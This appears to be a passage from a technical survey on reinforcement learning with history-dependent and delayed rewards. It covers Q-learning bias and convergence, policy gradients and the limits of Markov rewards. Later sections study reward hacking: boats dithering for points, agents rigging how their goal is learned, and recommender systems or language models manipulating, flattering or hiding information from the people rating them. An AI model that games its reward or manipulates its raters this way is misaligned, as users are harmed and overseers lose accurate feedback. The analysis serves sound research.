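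The delay causes this error. If each reward arrived on the step that earned it, $D$ would be worth 0 and $a_1$ would be worth 1. With the delay, the loss from $B$ enters the value of $D$, and the update passes it back to an action at $A$ that did not cause it. An agent that averaged its actual returns would not make this mistake, because every return after $a_1$ is $\gamma$.

The agent's early behaviour can also decide which policy it learns. If $a_0$ in the example earned $-0.5$ instead of 0.01, the agent would prefer $a_1$ only if $(p-1)/(p+1) > -0.5$, which means $p > 1/3$. An agent that starts out choosing $a_1$ half the time then learns the right policy, but one that starts out choosing it a quarter of the time learns the wrong one. The second agent's estimates stay wrong because of how it behaves.

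### Off-policy bias

Many algorithms keep past steps in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly, although the policy has changed since the agent collected them. Learning from another policy's data is called off-policy learning. If the reward is Markov, this doesn't bias the average reward learned for an action in a given state, because the expected reward is the same whichever policy chose the action. But if the agent receives the total reward for an interval on its last step, that reward includes what the policy earned earlier in the interval, so its expected value can depend on which policy collected the data.

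Suppose an old policy earned 0 in the first part of the interval and then chose $x$ on the last step, while a newer policy earned 10 and then chose $y$. If the last choice makes no difference, the totals are 0 and 10. An algorithm that pools the data and estimates value from only the last state and action assigns 0 to $x$ and 10 to $y$. Even if $x$ were better by 2, the algorithm would still rank $y$ higher, by 10 to 2.

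The bias does not require such a clean split. For a total that is a plain sum, Han and colleagues derive the value that the algorithm learns for action $a$ in the last state $s$. Write $\beta_k(a \mid s)$ for the probability that policy $k$ chooses $a$ there, and $H_k$ for the average reward it has earned earlier in the interval. If the policies reached $s$ equally often, the learned value is

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \frac{\sum_k \beta_k(a \mid s)\, H_k}{\sum_k \beta_k(a \mid s)}.$$

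If the old policy chose $x$ 90% of the time and the newer one chose $y$ 90% of the time, the second term is 1 for $x$ and 9 for $y$. If all the data come from one policy, the second term is the same for every action and the actions are ranked correctly. Using fresh data therefore removes the bias on the last step but not fixed-point bias, which arose in the $A$ and $B$ example even though all the data were fresh. A similar mix-up between earlier actions and the current one can teach a Q-learner with $\gamma = 0$, which should pursue only immediate reward, to cooperate even though cooperating lowers that reward.

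Interval totals also make the reward noisy, because it is 0 on most steps and then jumps to the whole total. These problems can act together. Han and colleagues tested Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used off-policy algorithm, on four simulated robots. Its relative performance fell from 0.62 with ten-step intervals to 0.17 with sixty-step intervals.

### What Q-learning converges to

The theorem of Watkins and Dayan does not cover these tasks, but Q-learning often converges on them anyway. Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, prove that, with finitely many states and actions, the table converges from any starting values if the agent explores as thoroughly as Watkins and Dayan require and two other conditions hold:

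- the step size for each entry shrinks as one over its number of visits, plus one;
- for each state and action, the average reward and the frequency of each next state settle down in the long run.

The last condition is an ergodicity condition, meaning that averages over one long run approach fixed values. The reward may depend on history in any way that allows this. Write $\bar{r}(s,a)$ for the long-run average reward and $\bar{p}(s' \mid s,a)$ for the long-run frequency of each next state. The table converges to the solution of

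$$Q(s,a) = \bar{r}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar{p}(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_b Q(s',b).$$

This is the Bellman optimality equation of an MDP that approximates the real task, built from the averages the agent observed while exploring. Q-learning solves this MDP correctly, but how well the solution works in the real task depends on how closely the two resemble each other.

For the corridor robot they do not resemble each other enough. A randomly wandering robot delivers a parcel on one in four of its moves right from cell 4, so the approximating MDP gives a reward of 0.25 for that move and zero for every other. Its best policy is to step back and forth between cells 4 and 5. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the table's value for moving right from cell 4 is $0.25/(1-0.81) \approx 1.32$. A robot that follows this policy delivers at most one parcel and then receives no more reward. Other ways of exploring change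 the 0.25 but not the policy, because moving right from cell 4 is still the only move that is ever rewarded.

The robot could do better even without memory. If it always turns round at the ends of the corridor and tosses a coin to choose its direction everywhere else, it delivers a parcel every 32 steps on average. This is the best long-run rate possible for a memoryless policy, though a robot with memory can deliver one every 8 steps. Q-learning cannot find this coin-tossing policy because it picks one action per state. Majeed and Hutter (2018), in *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes*, cite a 1994 result by Singh and colleagues that applies here. When the agent cannot see the full state, the best policy may need to be random or change over time, and it can be arbitrarily better than the best fixed choice of one action per state.

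The loss can also be small. Kara and Yüksel simulated a machine in which a fault on one step makes another more likely on the next. Here the hidden history affects the transitions rather than the costs. When its input was only whether the machine was working, Q-learning learned to repair the machine whenever it was broken, at a discounted cost of about 1.66. When it also had information from the previous step, it learned to repair the machine only after two broken steps in a row, and the cost fell to about 1.59. Waiting is better because the fault behind a new breakdown has a 60% chance of continuing, and the repair fails if it does.

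Chandak, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments*, bound how wrong the table can be. They assume rewards between 0 and 1 and a fixed exploration policy. Suppose that knowing the full history, rather than just the state and action, never changes the probability of any event in the next observation by more than $\varepsilon$. The table then differs from the optimal history-based Q-values by at most

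$$\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

In their model, the reward is a function of the state, the action and the next observation, so a history-dependent reward has to be part of the observation. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the error is at most 1, while Q-values can be as high as 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound rises to 100, the highest possible Q-value, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is even weaker for the corridor, where knowing that the robot carries a parcel raises the probability of a delivery from 0.25 to 1, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.75. Kara and Yüksel object that requiring the limit to hold for every possible history is too strict for many problems in which the error is small only on average.

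The bound also applies to the limit of training, and real runs stop earlier. Chandak and colleagues split the error at a finite time into the usual terms and an extra term caused by the dependence on history. The extra term disappears in the long run, but they found no good bound on how quickly.

In practice, agents seldom explore with a fixed policy. Most usually take the action with the highest current estimate, so the policy changes whenever two estimates swap order. The approximating MDP changes with the policy, and the estimates may never converge. Majeed and Hutter cite a 2002 result by Perkins and Pendrith that a stable solution exists if the policy varies smoothly with the estimates. That solution can still earn much less reward than a policy that keeps switching.

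Other methods also have convergence results. *Approximate Information State Based Convergence Analysis Of Recurrent Q-learning* (Seyedsalehi, Akbarzadeh and Sinha, 2023) shows that a tabular form of Q-learning that compresses the history into a memory converges even if that memory is not Markov. *Commit to the Bit* (2026) introduces Committed Q-learning for finite environments where each hidden state always produces the same observation. The paper proves that the algorithm converges to the best memoryless policy if an assumption called rewire-robustness holds. This policy is a better target than the solution of an approximating MDP, but it still averages only 0.5 in the exclusive-or task.

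### When Q-learning keeps its full guarantee

Majeed and Hutter identify a class of history-dependent processes in which Q-learning still finds the optimal Q-values. In these processes, any two histories that lead to the same state have the same optimal Q-value for each action. The usual conditions on rewards, step sizes and exploration still apply, but the exploration policy can change during learning.

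In one of their examples, an agent has to enter the right key in each of three states. The environment accepts a right key with a probability $p$ equal to the share of keys it has accepted so far, with a minimum of 0.01, so the odds depend on the whole history. In the first state, a right key earns $3 - \gamma - 2\gamma p$. The next state is worth 3 if the environment accepts the key and 1 if it rejects it. The Q-value of the right key is therefore

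$$3 - \gamma - 2\gamma p + \gamma\left[3p + (1-p)\right] = 3.$$

The reward falls by exactly as much as the prospects improve, so the history cancels out. Q-learning found the right values in simulation.

Such exact cancellation is unlikely to happen by accident. It is also impossible in a DRMDP, or in any task where the transitions are Markov and only the reward depends on history. In such a task, if the optimal Q-values depend only on the state and action, then so does the discounted future value. The expected reward is the rest of the Q-value, so it must also depend only on the state and action, which would make the reward Markov.

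Majeed and Hutter call their condition necessary for Q-learning to converge, but they mean convergence to the true optimal Q-values. Without the condition, no table with one entry per state and action can represent those values. The table can still converge to other values, so their claim is compatible with the theorems of Kara and Yüksel and of Chandak and colleagues.

### Policy gradients from whole episodes

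Policy gradient methods work differently. They adjust the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly, making actions more likely when good returns follow them. For an episode of $H$ steps, let $R_{t:H}$ be the sum of the rewards from step $t$ to the end. The gradient of the expected return $J$ is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} R_{t:H}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

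The derivation does not need a Markov reward. The total reward can be any function of the episode, because the probability of an episode is a product of the agent's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, and only the action probabilities depend on $\theta$. A single episode is enough for an unbiased estimate of the gradient, meaning one that is right on average.

This avoids fixed-point bias. In the $A$ and $B$ example, raising $p$ increases the expected return at a rate of $0.495\gamma$, so the gradient always points towards $a_1$. In the corridor, a memoryless policy trained this way can learn to choose actions at random, which Q-learning cannot. *An Analysis of non-Markov Automata Games* (Pendrith and McGarity, 1997) reached a related conclusion by treating the choice in each state as a separate player in a game. If the agent learns from actual, undiscounted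 returns, then for a broad class of non-Markov processes the best memoryless policy is still an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing alone.

An unbiased gradient can improve a policy only within its class. In the exclusive-or task, every memoryless policy averages 0.5, so the true gradient is zero everywhere. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a memory along with the policy. After each observation, the agent samples a new value for a small internal state from learned probabilities, then acts on that state alone. Treating this update as another action gives an unbiased gradient for both the memory and the policy, even if observations and rewards depend on the whole history.

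Their convergence proof guarantees only that the gradient shrinks towards zero, and a zero gradient need not mean a good policy. Give the exclusive-or agent one bit of memory. Let $u$ be how much more likely the bit is to be on after $A_0$ than after $A_1$, and let $v$ be how much more likely the agent is to choose 1 when the bit is on than when it is off. The average reward is

$$\tfrac12 (1 + uv).$$

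With $u = v = 1$ the agent succeeds every time. But if the memory does not yet separate the two starts and the choice does not yet depend on the memory, then $u = v = 0$. The gradient is zero at this point because changing either one alone does not improve the agent's success rate. Random noise can push the agent away from this point, but progress near it is slow. Morimura, Ota and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Gradient Algorithms with Monte Carlo Tree Learning for Non-Markov Decision Processes*, also warn that policy gradients can get stuck on plateaus. *Recurrent Natural Policy Gradient for POMDPs* proves guarantees for policies whose memory is a recurrent network, and finds that long-term dependencies cause the failures.

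Seeing only the total reward also makes the agent's estimates noisier. Suppose two actions differ by 1 in expected reward, and the reward on each step has a standard deviation of 1. If the agent sees each reward immediately, 8 tries of each action bring the standard error of the difference down to 0.5. If it sees only the total of 100 independent steps, the same precision takes 800 tries of each. The agent also needs new data whenever the policy changes, because the formula averages over episodes from the current policy.

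Kar and colleagues' bound on the average squared gradient scales with $H^{3.5}/\sqrt{K}$, where $H$ is the length of an episode and $K$ is the number of episodes. If episodes were twice as long, it would take 128 times as many to keep the same bound. This is a worst case, and real training may need far fewer. On five simulated tasks, including one in which a machine's hidden wear depends on its use and repair, their method beat two others that learn a memory by predicting observations. Some of its learning curves fluctuated widely, which Kar and colleagues attribute to noisy gradients.

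The usual way to reduce the noise is to train a critic, a second model that estimates Q-values, and use its estimates in place of the actual returns. If the critic's only input is the current state and it is trained on its own estimate for the next state, fixed-point bias comes back. A critic that takes the full history as input would avoid this, but Kar and colleagues note that nobody knows how to train one efficiently in general, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. A safer option is to subtract from each return a baseline that does not depend on the action, which reduces noise and leaves the gradient unbiased.

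GRPO, as used to train language models, is close to the whole-episode approach because it scores whole answers and does not train a critic. A reward that depends on the order of the model's steps therefore causes no fixed-point bias. GRPO's estimate is not exactly the gradient of the expected reward, however, because dividing by the group's standard deviation gives some prompts more weight than others. If a summary has replaced part of the transcript, the model can learn only policies that work from the information that remains.

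### Which guarantees survive

| Guarantee | What it needs | What replaces it when the reward is not Markov |
|---|---|---|
| Some memoryless policy is optimal | Markov rewards and transitions | In a DRMDP, some policy that uses the whole interval so far is optimal. The state and step count are enough under the stronger form of past-invariance. |
| The Q-table converges | One true average reward for each state and action, with enough exploration and suitable step sizes | The table still converges if the long-run averages settle. |
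| The Q-table's limit is the true optimal Q-values | The same conditions | The limit solves an approximating MDP that depends on how the agent explored. |
| Choosing the actions with the highest Q-values never makes a policy worse | Correct Q-values for the current policy | Q-values based on the state alone give no such guarantee. Q-values based on the interval so far do, under the stronger form of past-invariance. |
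| Old data can be reused | The same expected reward whichever policy chose the action | The Q-value must take the interval so far as an input. |
| Whole-episode policy gradients are unbiased | Fresh episodes from the current policy | The guarantee survives, but only within the chosen class of policies. Noise grows with the length of the episode, and training may stop at a poor policy. |

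## How agents exploit rewards that ignore or misread history

An engineer can restore the convergence guarantees by replacing a history-dependent reward with a Markov one. For the corridor robot, an obvious choice is a reward of 1 each time it enters cell 5, with or without a parcel. This reward depends only on the robot's cell and move, so Q-learning will find the best policy for that reward.

That policy delivers at most one parcel. A robot that walks the whole corridor enters cell 5 once every eight steps and earns 0.125 a step. One that steps back and forth between cells 4 and 5 enters cell 5 every two steps and earns 0.5 a step. Discounting does not help. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot about to enter cell 5 earns a discounted return of $1/(1-0.9^2) \approx 5.26$ from the short loop and only $1/(1-0.9^8) \approx 1.76$ from the full walk.

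Q-learning also settled on the short loop when trained on the true delivery reward, but in that case a memory of the parcel would let the robot learn the full walk. With the entry reward, memory would not change the robot's behavior, because the short loop is the best policy even for a robot that remembers everything.

### Loops that earn reward

Randløv and Alstrøm described a similar loop in 1998. They were training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, and at first they rewarded it for moving closer without penalising it for moving away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, collecting reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

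In a better-known case, from the video game CoastRunners, a boat spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the race track (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*). *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a miniature version called the boat race. The boat moves on a ring of eight cells, four of which have arrows pointing clockwise. It earns 3 for entering an arrow cell in the direction of the arrow and loses 1 on every step. An episode lasts 100 steps.

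A lap takes eight steps and passes four arrows, so it earns $4 \times 3 - 8 = 4$, or 0.5 per step. Stepping onto an arrow and back off again earns $3 - 2 = 1$ in two steps, which is also 0.5 per step. Either way, the boat can collect 50 points in an episode. But the boat's hidden performance score is its clockwise motion minus its counter-clockwise motion, so stepping back and forth scores zero.

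Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, and both learned to dither instead of racing. The two strategies earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour laps, and the two-step loop is probably easier to learn. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that a network trained on the arrow reward with a third algorithm, PPO, also learns the exploit by itself. The paper's ten starting networks had to be well-behaved, so they were trained on the hidden score instead.

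That choice worked because the hidden score is itself a Markov reward. It rewards each clockwise move and penalizes each counter-clockwise one, so it can be computed from the boat's position and move alone. The bicycle's designers could likewise have penalized moving away as much as they rewarded moving closer. Leike and colleagues note that the arrow reward is not potential-shaped. A potential-based reward assigns each position a fixed score and rewards each move by the change in that score, so without discounting, the total reward is zero for any route that ends where it began. This would stop the boat from moving back and forth for reward, but a full lap would also total zero, so the designer would still need a separate reward for laps.

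In these examples the designers picked a poor Markov reward when a better one was available, but the corridor robot's designers have no better one to pick if the state contains only the cell number.

### Visit counts

The reason becomes clear if one adds up a policy's rewards in a different order. Instead of following the agent step by step, count how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Skalse and colleagues write this discounted visit count as

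$$F^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}(S_t = s, A_t = a)\right],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the reward is Markov, with expected value $R(s,a)$, the policy's expected return is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^\pi(s,a).$$

Two policies with the same visit counts therefore have the same expected return, whatever numbers the designer chooses for $R$.

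In the exclusive-or task, an agent that always picks the number of its starting state has a true return of 0, and one that always picks the other number has a true return of 1. Both agents start in $A_0$ and $A_1$ equally often, and both choose 0 and 1 equally often at $B$. Their visit counts are therefore identical, so they earn the same under every Markov reward.

A similar argument works for the corridor. The full walk consists of eight moves: right from cells 1, 2, 3 and 4, then left from cells 5, 4, 3 and 2. The same eight moves make up four two-move loops, between cells 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5. Under any Markov reward, the full walk's reward per step is therefore the average of the four loops' rewards per step. An average can't exceed its highest member, so at least one loop earns at least as much per step as the full walk. None of the loops delivers more than one parcel.

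Suppose the designers try to encourage the full walk by also giving a reward of 1 for each entry to cell 1. The full walk now earns 0.25 a step, but the loops at the two ends each earn 0.5. Other reward values change which loop earns the most, but the full walk can at best tie with it.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines whether a designer can always convey a task to a learner through a Markov reward. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The paper proves that each of these three types includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

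The problem can arise even when every acceptable policy is memoryless. In one example with two states and two actions, the acceptable policies are the two that use each action in exactly one state. If both policies are optimal, both actions must be optimal in each state. The two policies that use the same action everywhere are then also optimal, although the designer wanted to exclude them. Another example is the instruction "always move the same direction" on a grid. The agent may choose any direction at first but must then keep to it, and its position does not record its choice.

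Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides whether a task is expressible, provided that the environment is finite and its transition probabilities are known. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

- Compute the visit counts of every acceptable policy, and of every other policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action.
- Search for reward values that give all the acceptable policies the same return and all the others a lower one, with as large a gap as possible. This is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently.
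- If the largest possible gap is zero, no Markov reward expresses the task.

The experiments used randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible, and the proportion rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. This shows that the problem is not limited to a few contrived examples, but the results are weak evidence of how often real tasks are inexpressible, because random sets are not a sample of what people want.

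Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied goals that people commonly have. They acknowledge that for any single deterministic memoryless policy, some Markov reward makes it optimal. But an agent in a complex task rarely finds the optimal policy, so they also require the reward to rank all the imperfect policies correctly. Markov rewards fail to meet this standard for most goals of three kinds.

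**Balancing several objectives.** Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can combine objectives only as a weighted sum. Suppose one action earns a point for Ann, another earns a point for Ben, and the goal is to maximize the smaller of their expected totals. If the agent picks Ann's action with probability $p$, the best choice is $p = \tfrac12$. A weighted sum of the two totals is a straight line in $p$, so it is highest at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$, unless the weights are equal and every $p$ gives the same sum.

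**Avoiding risk.** Many people would rather have a certain 5 points than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this with a curved utility function, in which each extra point is worth less than the one before. The value of the next point then depends on how many the agent already has, which is part of its history. Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same way, and $\gamma$ is at least 0.5, the return under one is a rescaled and shifted version of the return under the other. Replacing one Markov reward with another therefore cannot curve the return as risk aversion requires.

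**Keeping options open.** An instruction such as "you should always be able to return to the start" is about what the agent could do, even if it never does it. In any one environment, a Markov reward can penalise every state from which the agent can't return to the start. But the designer has to work out which states those are, and the list will be wrong in a different environment.

In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) found another limit, which applies when objectives have different discount factors. In the paper's example, an agent chooses between work and play at each step. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted sums gives the following values.

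| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again and ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table. Both objectives are Markov, and the problem comes only from combining them. Pitis proves that no Markov reward can combine arbitrary objectives of this kind while meeting three conditions. The combination must satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice, value two options equally whenever every objective does, and lead to plans that the agent will still prefer later.

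### Does a richer state solve the problem?

All these results hold the state fixed, so an obvious remedy is to change it. Pitis does this for the work-and-play agent by adding one weight per objective to the state. Each weight shrinks at every step by that objective's discount factor. After one step of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth $0.9 \times 3 = 2.70$, while playing once more first is worth $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 3 = 2.68$, so the agent now keeps to its plan.

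Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, make the general case. The reward hypothesis, due to Richard Sutton, holds that maximising the expected sum of a reward can capture everything people mean by goals. Bowling and colleagues describe a goal as a set of preferences over histories, and over lotteries between histories. If these preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory, there is a utility function $u$ that represents them. The reward for a new step $t$ after history $h$ can then simply be the gain in utility:

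$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

This always works, but the reward may depend on the entire history. For a Markov reward, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Roughly, adding the same first step to any two histories must scale the difference in their values by a fixed factor. Without discounting, that factor is 1, so it should not matter which of two equally likely histories gets the extra step.

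The corridor breaks this axiom if histories record only cells and moves. For example, the extra step could be a move right from cell 1, where a robot that was carrying nothing has just picked up a parcel. One history is a walk from cell 2 to cell 5, and the other is pacing between cells 2 and 3. Adding the step to the walk produces a delivery, but adding it to the pacing doesn't, so it matters which history gets the step. If the state also records whether the robot holds a parcel, a walk with a parcel and a walk without one are different histories. The first is worth 1 and the second 0, whatever came before, and the axiom holds.

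*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) supports this view with an agent that alternates between two states. A reward machine can rank the agent's policies in a way that no Markov reward on the original states can.

The two sides do not contradict each other. Abel, Pitis, and Skalse and Abate show that a given state can make a goal inexpressible. Bowling and colleagues show that enough history makes it expressible again if the preferences obey the four axioms. For the examples so far, this means:

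| Goal | Does adding history to the state help? |
|---|---|
| Exclusive-or and parcel delivery | Yes, one remembered fact is enough |
| Work and play | Yes, with one number per objective |
| Curved utility of the total | Yes, with the total so far and the time elapsed |
| The smaller of two expected totals | No |
| Always being able to return | No, it requires knowledge of the environment |

The fourth goal fails because it violates independence, one of the four axioms. Always helping Ann and always helping Ben are equally bad, since each leaves someone with nothing. Independence then requires a coin toss between these two plans to be just as bad, but the coin toss is better than either plan when judged by expected totals.

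Even where history helps in principle, storing it can take a lot of memory. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute a reward that depends on the full history. Abel and colleagues doubt that such rewards are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly. Both the reward code and the agent need access to the stored history.

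### A formal definition of reward hacking

A proxy does not have to match the true reward exactly to be useful. It would be enough if improving the proxy return never made the true return worse. Skalse and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. Two rewards with expected returns $J_1$ and $J_2$ are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

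$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

The rewards are unhackable if no such pair of policies exists. The entry reward and the delivery reward are hackable whenever the set includes both the full walk and the short loop.

In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room adds 1 to the true return. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, although the second option is truly better. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or does not. The kitchen can add at most 1 to the true return, so it can never outweigh a difference in how many of the other rooms are clean.

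This protection fails when policies can be random. For example, one robot might clean only the attic, with probability 0.6, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The first scores higher on the proxy (0.6 versus 0.5) but lower on the true reward (0.6 versus 1.5).

Skalse and colleagues consider the set of all memoryless policies, including random ones, in any finite MDP. They prove that two Markov rewards are unhackable on this set only if they rank the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. The paper's abstract mentions only the second possibility.

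The proof relies on the expected return being a weighted sum of visit counts, so each reward has one direction in which changing the counts raises the return fastest. If this direction differs between the true reward and the proxy, some small change in the visit counts raises one return and lowers the other. Slightly shifting an action's probability in a random policy can produce such a change. Switching between deterministic policies makes the visit counts jump, and the rewards may not disagree on any of these jumps. Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite set of policies with at least two different sets of visit counts, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

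Considering only policies that already do well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies, does not avoid the problem, because both sets still leave room for small policy changes in every direction.

The theorem assumes that the true reward is Markov. In the exclusive-or task it is not, but visit counts lead to a similar conclusion. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 for choosing 1 at $B$ and 0 for choosing 0. An agent that always picks the opposite of its starting number scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. A second agent matches its starting number, except that after $A_0$ it chooses 1 with probability 0.02. It scores higher on the proxy, at 0.51, but only 0.01 on the true reward. A similar pair of agents exists for any Markov proxy that distinguishes between the two choices at $B$. If policies can use memory, the only unhackable Markov proxies in this task are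 those that give every policy the same return.

These results are less alarming given how strict the definition is. Any disagreement between the proxy and the true reward counts, however small it is and however unlikely training is to reach the policies involved. The definition is also symmetric, so a proxy counts as hackable if some complicated policy does badly on it but very well on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent solving climate change while learning to wash dishes, which is unlikely. They stress that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking, and recommend checking a policy trained on a learned reward before deploying it. The checks have to continue throughout training, because in some experiments the true return at first rose with the proxy return and then suddenly collapsed.

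### Learning the reward while maximising it

The proxies discussed so far omit part of the history. A reward can also depend on history through something the agent can influence, such as a person's answers to its questions.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The first parent's answer becomes the child's goal, and a banker's rewards are easier to get. In the paper's simulation, some money, worth 10 to a banker, is one step north of the agent, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, is one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. If the agent asks neither parent, it gives the two goals equal weight.

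They compare this ordinary agent with a counterfactual agent, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her. That answer is also the standard for judging both agents. The agents know in advance which answers are possible.

| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Its return by its own standard | Its return by the mother's standard | Return of the counterfactual agent |
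|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, with either answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows his advice | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

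In the first row, the agent already knows what the mother will say, but it takes four extra steps to get her to say it because only her actual answer changes its goal. In the second, it avoids a question whose answer would make its goal harder to achieve. Armstrong and colleagues call learning processes like these riggable because the agent's behaviour can change which reward it should expect to learn.

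The process in the third row is unriggable, because each goal is equally likely whichever parent the agent asks. The agent can still influence the result by asking the nearer parent, who gives the wrong advice half the time. Such influence can be serious, as in a chess example where a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, the agent can press a switch that reverses its goal. Whether or not the agent presses it, the goal is a win for white with probability one half, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that presses the switch has to lose the game, which is much easier than winning.

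Only the last row is uninfluenceable, because there facts about the world determine the right reward and the agent only discovers them. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. They also show that any learning process becomes uninfluenceable if the agent pursues the reward it would have learned under a fixed default policy. For instance, a designer could tell the agent to maximise the reward that somebody would have written in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what that person would have written.

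This remedy requires designers to settle much in advance, including the default policy and what counts as a genuine answer. The agent must also work out what would have happened in a situation that never occurred. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so their remedy conflicts with correcting an agent's goals along the way.

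A richer state does not help here, because the simulated agents' state already included their belief about the right goal. This made the reward Markov, and Q-learning found the policies that were best by the agents' own standard.

### Changing the person who gives the reward

The parents in that example have fixed opinions. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) covers people whose opinions change, partly because of what the agent does. It models this with a dynamic-reward MDP, which is unrelated to the delayed-reward MDP. The reward for a step is $R_\theta(s, a, s')$, where $\theta$ is everything about the person that affects their judgement, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change $\theta$ as well as the state.

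In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. He rates this at −100 at first, but at +100 once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist. If the reward at each step is Bob's rating at that time, showing him conspiracy theories three times in a row gives a total of $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$. For any task of three steps or more, the best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks have roughly this objective, since each click reflects the user's current preferences.

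Adding $\theta$ to the state would make the reward Markov, and a good algorithm would then find this policy more reliably. The designers would still have to decide which version of Bob should judge the outcome. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of making that choice and find drawbacks in all of them.

If Bob as he is at the end judges everything, an agent can gain reward by converting him, even in a single step. In their view, the usual way of training language models on human ratings is similar, because people compare answers after reading them. A model can then gain reward by flattering its raters or hiding information from them.

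If the initial Bob judges everything, the system has no reason to win his later approval, but it may prevent him from changing his mind. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would convert him back whenever he recovered. Following someone's initial wishes can also make them unhappy. Derek, in another example, longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would rate every step at −10.

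Having the system consider only the next step removes the incentive for slow manipulation, but not for manipulation that works immediately. Clickbait raises engagement right away and reduces users' trust later, so a system that ignores the future has an incentive to use it. Carroll and colleagues note that this problem was one motive for YouTube's experiments with longer horizons.

The most cautious of the eight objectives allows only policies that every possible version of the person would consider at least as good as the system doing nothing. This rules out converting Bob, but it can also rule out almost every other policy, and in Bob's case it leaves only doing nothing.

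Carroll and colleagues also define influence: a policy influences a person if their judgements develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. To estimate this difference, a developer could randomly withhold the system from some users and ask both groups to rate the same examples at the start and end of the trial. A gap between the groups would reveal influence, but the developer would still have to decide whether people wanted that influence, as they might from a tutor or a therapist.

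## Correcting for a known or random delay

A delay is easier to correct than most of these problems if the engineer knows what arrives late and by how much. The correction helps an agent maximise the reward it receives, but it cannot fix a reward that does not capture what the designers want.

### Rewards that arrive a fixed number of steps late

If every Markov reward arrives $d$ steps late in a task without end, the expected return of a policy $\pi$ is

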